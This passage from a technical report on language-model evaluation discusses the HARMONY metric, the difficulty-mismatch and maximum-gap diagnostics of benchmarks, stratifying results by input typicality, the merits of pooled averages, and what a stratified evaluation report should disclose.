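Uzunoğlu and colleagues say they intended HARMONY to describe how performance is distributed rather than how much it varies, and that it should accompany subdomain results. These examples strongly support that advice. A low value is a reason to look at the clusters, but a high value doesn't show that the model is equally good at everything.

HARMONY also measures evenness across topics, which is different from closeness to the training data. A cluster of questions on genetics may cover both textbook facts that appear in thousands of documents and obscure ones that appear in two. An evaluator could use typicality strata in the formula instead of topics, since the formula uses only the size and accuracy of each group. But if they split the test into halves by typicality, HARMONY would be 1 however large the accuracy gap between the halves, so they should report the gap itself.

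Each model's predictions define its clusters, so different models get different clusters, much as they would get different strata from their own perplexity. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with one fixed set of embedding-based clusters per benchmark. The two sets of HARMONY values correlated at 0.90 but differed by 0.11 on average. That is slightly more than the difference between the Qwen3 models' average HARMONY on college biology (0.85) and college physics (0.75), so small differences in HARMONY mean little.

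### Distance from a target and gaps in coverage

Other diagnostics examine the mix of test questions without reference to any one model's score. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, place every question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and compute two numbers:

- *Difficulty distribution mismatch* is the average distance the questions would have to move along the scale to match a target distribution.
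- *Maximum gap* is the longest stretch of the scale that contains no question.

For example, suppose four questions have difficulties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. An even spread would put them at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The actual difficulties differ from these values by 0.125, 0.275, 0.425 and 0.125, so the mismatch is the average difference, about 0.24. The maximum gap is 0.8, between the third and fourth questions.

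Sun and colleagues prove a result about each number. For the mismatch, suppose that one model's lead over another changes by at most L per unit of difficulty. Then:

|lead on the benchmark − lead under the target| ≤ L × mismatch

MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, has a mismatch of 0.164. If one model's lead over another changes by at most 20 points across the whole scale, the benchmark can distort that lead by at most 3.3 points. A model that leads by more than 3.3 points on the benchmark would then also lead under the target distribution.

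They prove that an improvement confined to a range of difficulty no wider than the maximum gap can be undetectable, however often the evaluator reruns the test. A wider range must include at least one question, so enough repeated runs will reveal the improvement.

They measured both numbers for 25 benchmarks, estimating difficulty with item response theory. In this theory, a model's chance of solving a question depends on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and both are estimated from the results of many models. For 21 of the benchmarks, they ran 12 models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters. The target was an even spread of difficulty, which they prove is the safest choice when nobody knows at which difficulties the models differ. Ten benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10, and eight had a maximum gap of at least 0.10. Some of the largest gaps were in small benchmarks,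 such as 0.217 for AMC23, which has 40 questions, but HumanEval, with 164 programming problems, had a gap of 0.165.

They also tested whether reducing the mismatch makes rankings more consistent. They pruned each of eight mathematics benchmarks toward an even spread and compared its ranking of the models with the ranking from the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, compared with 0.895 after random pruning. About 60% of the improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, and three of the eight did not improve.

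One method fills gaps by having a language model rewrite existing questions until their difficulty is close to the middle of a gap. Adding three of these questions to a benchmark reduced the total length of its three largest gaps by 33% on average, compared with 18% for a simpler rewriting method. This shows that evaluators can write questions of a chosen difficulty, but shorter gaps alone don't show that the new benchmarks detect more real improvements.

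### From difficulty to typicality

Both diagnostics need only a one-dimensional scale, so an evaluator can compute them for a typicality score. But an even spread is a poor target, because typicality scores have no natural units. A test spread evenly across document counts will look very uneven on a logarithmic scale. Sun and colleagues also rescale the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, which lets a single unusual input change both diagnostics.

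A better method is to express each test input's typicality as a percentile of the inputs expected in use. A percentile of 5 then means that the input is less typical than 95% of what users send. The target becomes an even spread, and the maximum gap is a share of actual use. If the test has no input below the tenth percentile, the gap is at least 0.1 and a tenth of users' inputs are less typical than anything in the test. This would reveal the empty stratum in the reweighting example. The method is easier to apply to typicality than to difficulty, because an evaluator can score users' inputs for typicality without running a dozen models on them or knowing the right answers.

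The guarantee about rankings carries over less well to typicality. Sun and colleagues estimate difficulty from models' results, so accuracy is almost bound to fall as difficulty rises. Typicality often predicts accuracy much less well, and the rare questions in a benchmark may be harder than the rare questions in use. The bound holds only if each model's average accuracy at a given typicality is the same in the benchmark and in use. It also does not protect against groups like the reversed subsets that Salaudeen and colleagues found, which distance from the training data did not identify.

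### The case for the pooled average

The pooled average has real advantages, beginning with precision. If Model 1's results come from 900 common inputs and 100 rare ones, the standard errors are:

| Figure | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 90.5% | 0.8 points |
| Average if 40% of inputs are rare | 77% | 2.0 |
| Rare stratum | 50% | 5.0 |
| Gap | 45 points | 5.1 |

A developer checking whether a small change improved the model is much more likely to detect an improvement in the pooled average than in the results for a single stratum, unless the change mainly affects rare inputs.

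Pooled averages are also easier to compare, because everyone who runs the same benchmark in the same way weights the inputs the same way. Typicality strata are comparable only if typicality is measured against the same reference corpus for every model, but a shared corpus describes each model's own training data less accurately.

A pooled average is also harder to report selectively than a stratified result. With three typicality scores, three sets of cut-offs and five summaries, there are 45 possible headline figures, and a developer or a critic could pick the one that best suits their case. The pooled average still depends on the mix of inputs the benchmark's makers chose, but they usually chose it before anyone tested the model.

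These are good reasons to keep the pooled average for comparing models on a shared test and for tracking small changes, but they don't make it a good forecast for a different mix of inputs. Model 1's pooled average has a 95% interval of about 89% to 92% on the test's mix. If 40% of users' inputs were rare, their average would be 77%, which is below that interval.

Evaluators can publish both the pooled average and the result for each typicality stratum. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for recording evaluation results, does the equivalent for benchmark suites. Its record for the HELM Capabilities suite labels the mean as a summary score and keeps it separate from the results on each benchmark. Readers can still see the mean under the suite, but the system leaves it out of leaderboards and averages that cover the whole collection. The same labels would work for a pooled average and its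 strata.

### What a report must state

Other people can check a stratified result only if they can rebuild the strata. This table lists what they need, with an invented example:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Reference distribution | The model's pretraining text, in a named public release |
| Typicality score | Number of documents that mention both the question's subject and its answer |
| Cut-offs | Fewer than 10, 10 to 1,000, more than 1,000 |
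| Counts | 120, 380 and 500 questions |
| Accuracy with intervals | 50% in the lowest stratum (95% Wilson interval 41% to 59%), and likewise for the others |
| When the strata were fixed | Before running the model, with a dated public record |

If the typicality score is based on embeddings, the report should state the embedding model, the length of the text segments, and the number of neighbours or the bandwidth. If the inputs are related, it should give the number of independent groups as well as the number of inputs. If it includes a reweighted average, it should give the weights and their source.

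Readers need to know when the evaluator fixed the strata to judge how far to trust the gap. *Rigor in AI* (2025) recommends pre-registration (publishing the plan before the study) and breaking results down by group. The two work well together because a published plan removes most of the evaluator's freedom to choose among the 45 headline figures. If the evaluator changed the strata after seeing results, the report should also give the results for the original strata.

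The report should also state when the result expires, since further training can make an atypical input typical. *Position* (2026), which treats evaluation scores as claims that expire, proposes that every score be reported with a validity window and the task, language, class of model and date it covers. It also proposes that evaluation software warn users when a sample is too small.

Publishing the result for each input, along with its typicality score, lets readers try other cut-offs and weights. It also reveals changes that cancel out in an average. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives an example from a dataset in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 pairings of a model and a benchmark, the median change in the overall score was 0.0068, while the median of the average change per question was 0.0678, about ten times as large. The pairings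 share questions and related models, so they count as one dataset rather than 32 separate confirmations. Gains and losses can cancel out in the same way within a typicality stratum.
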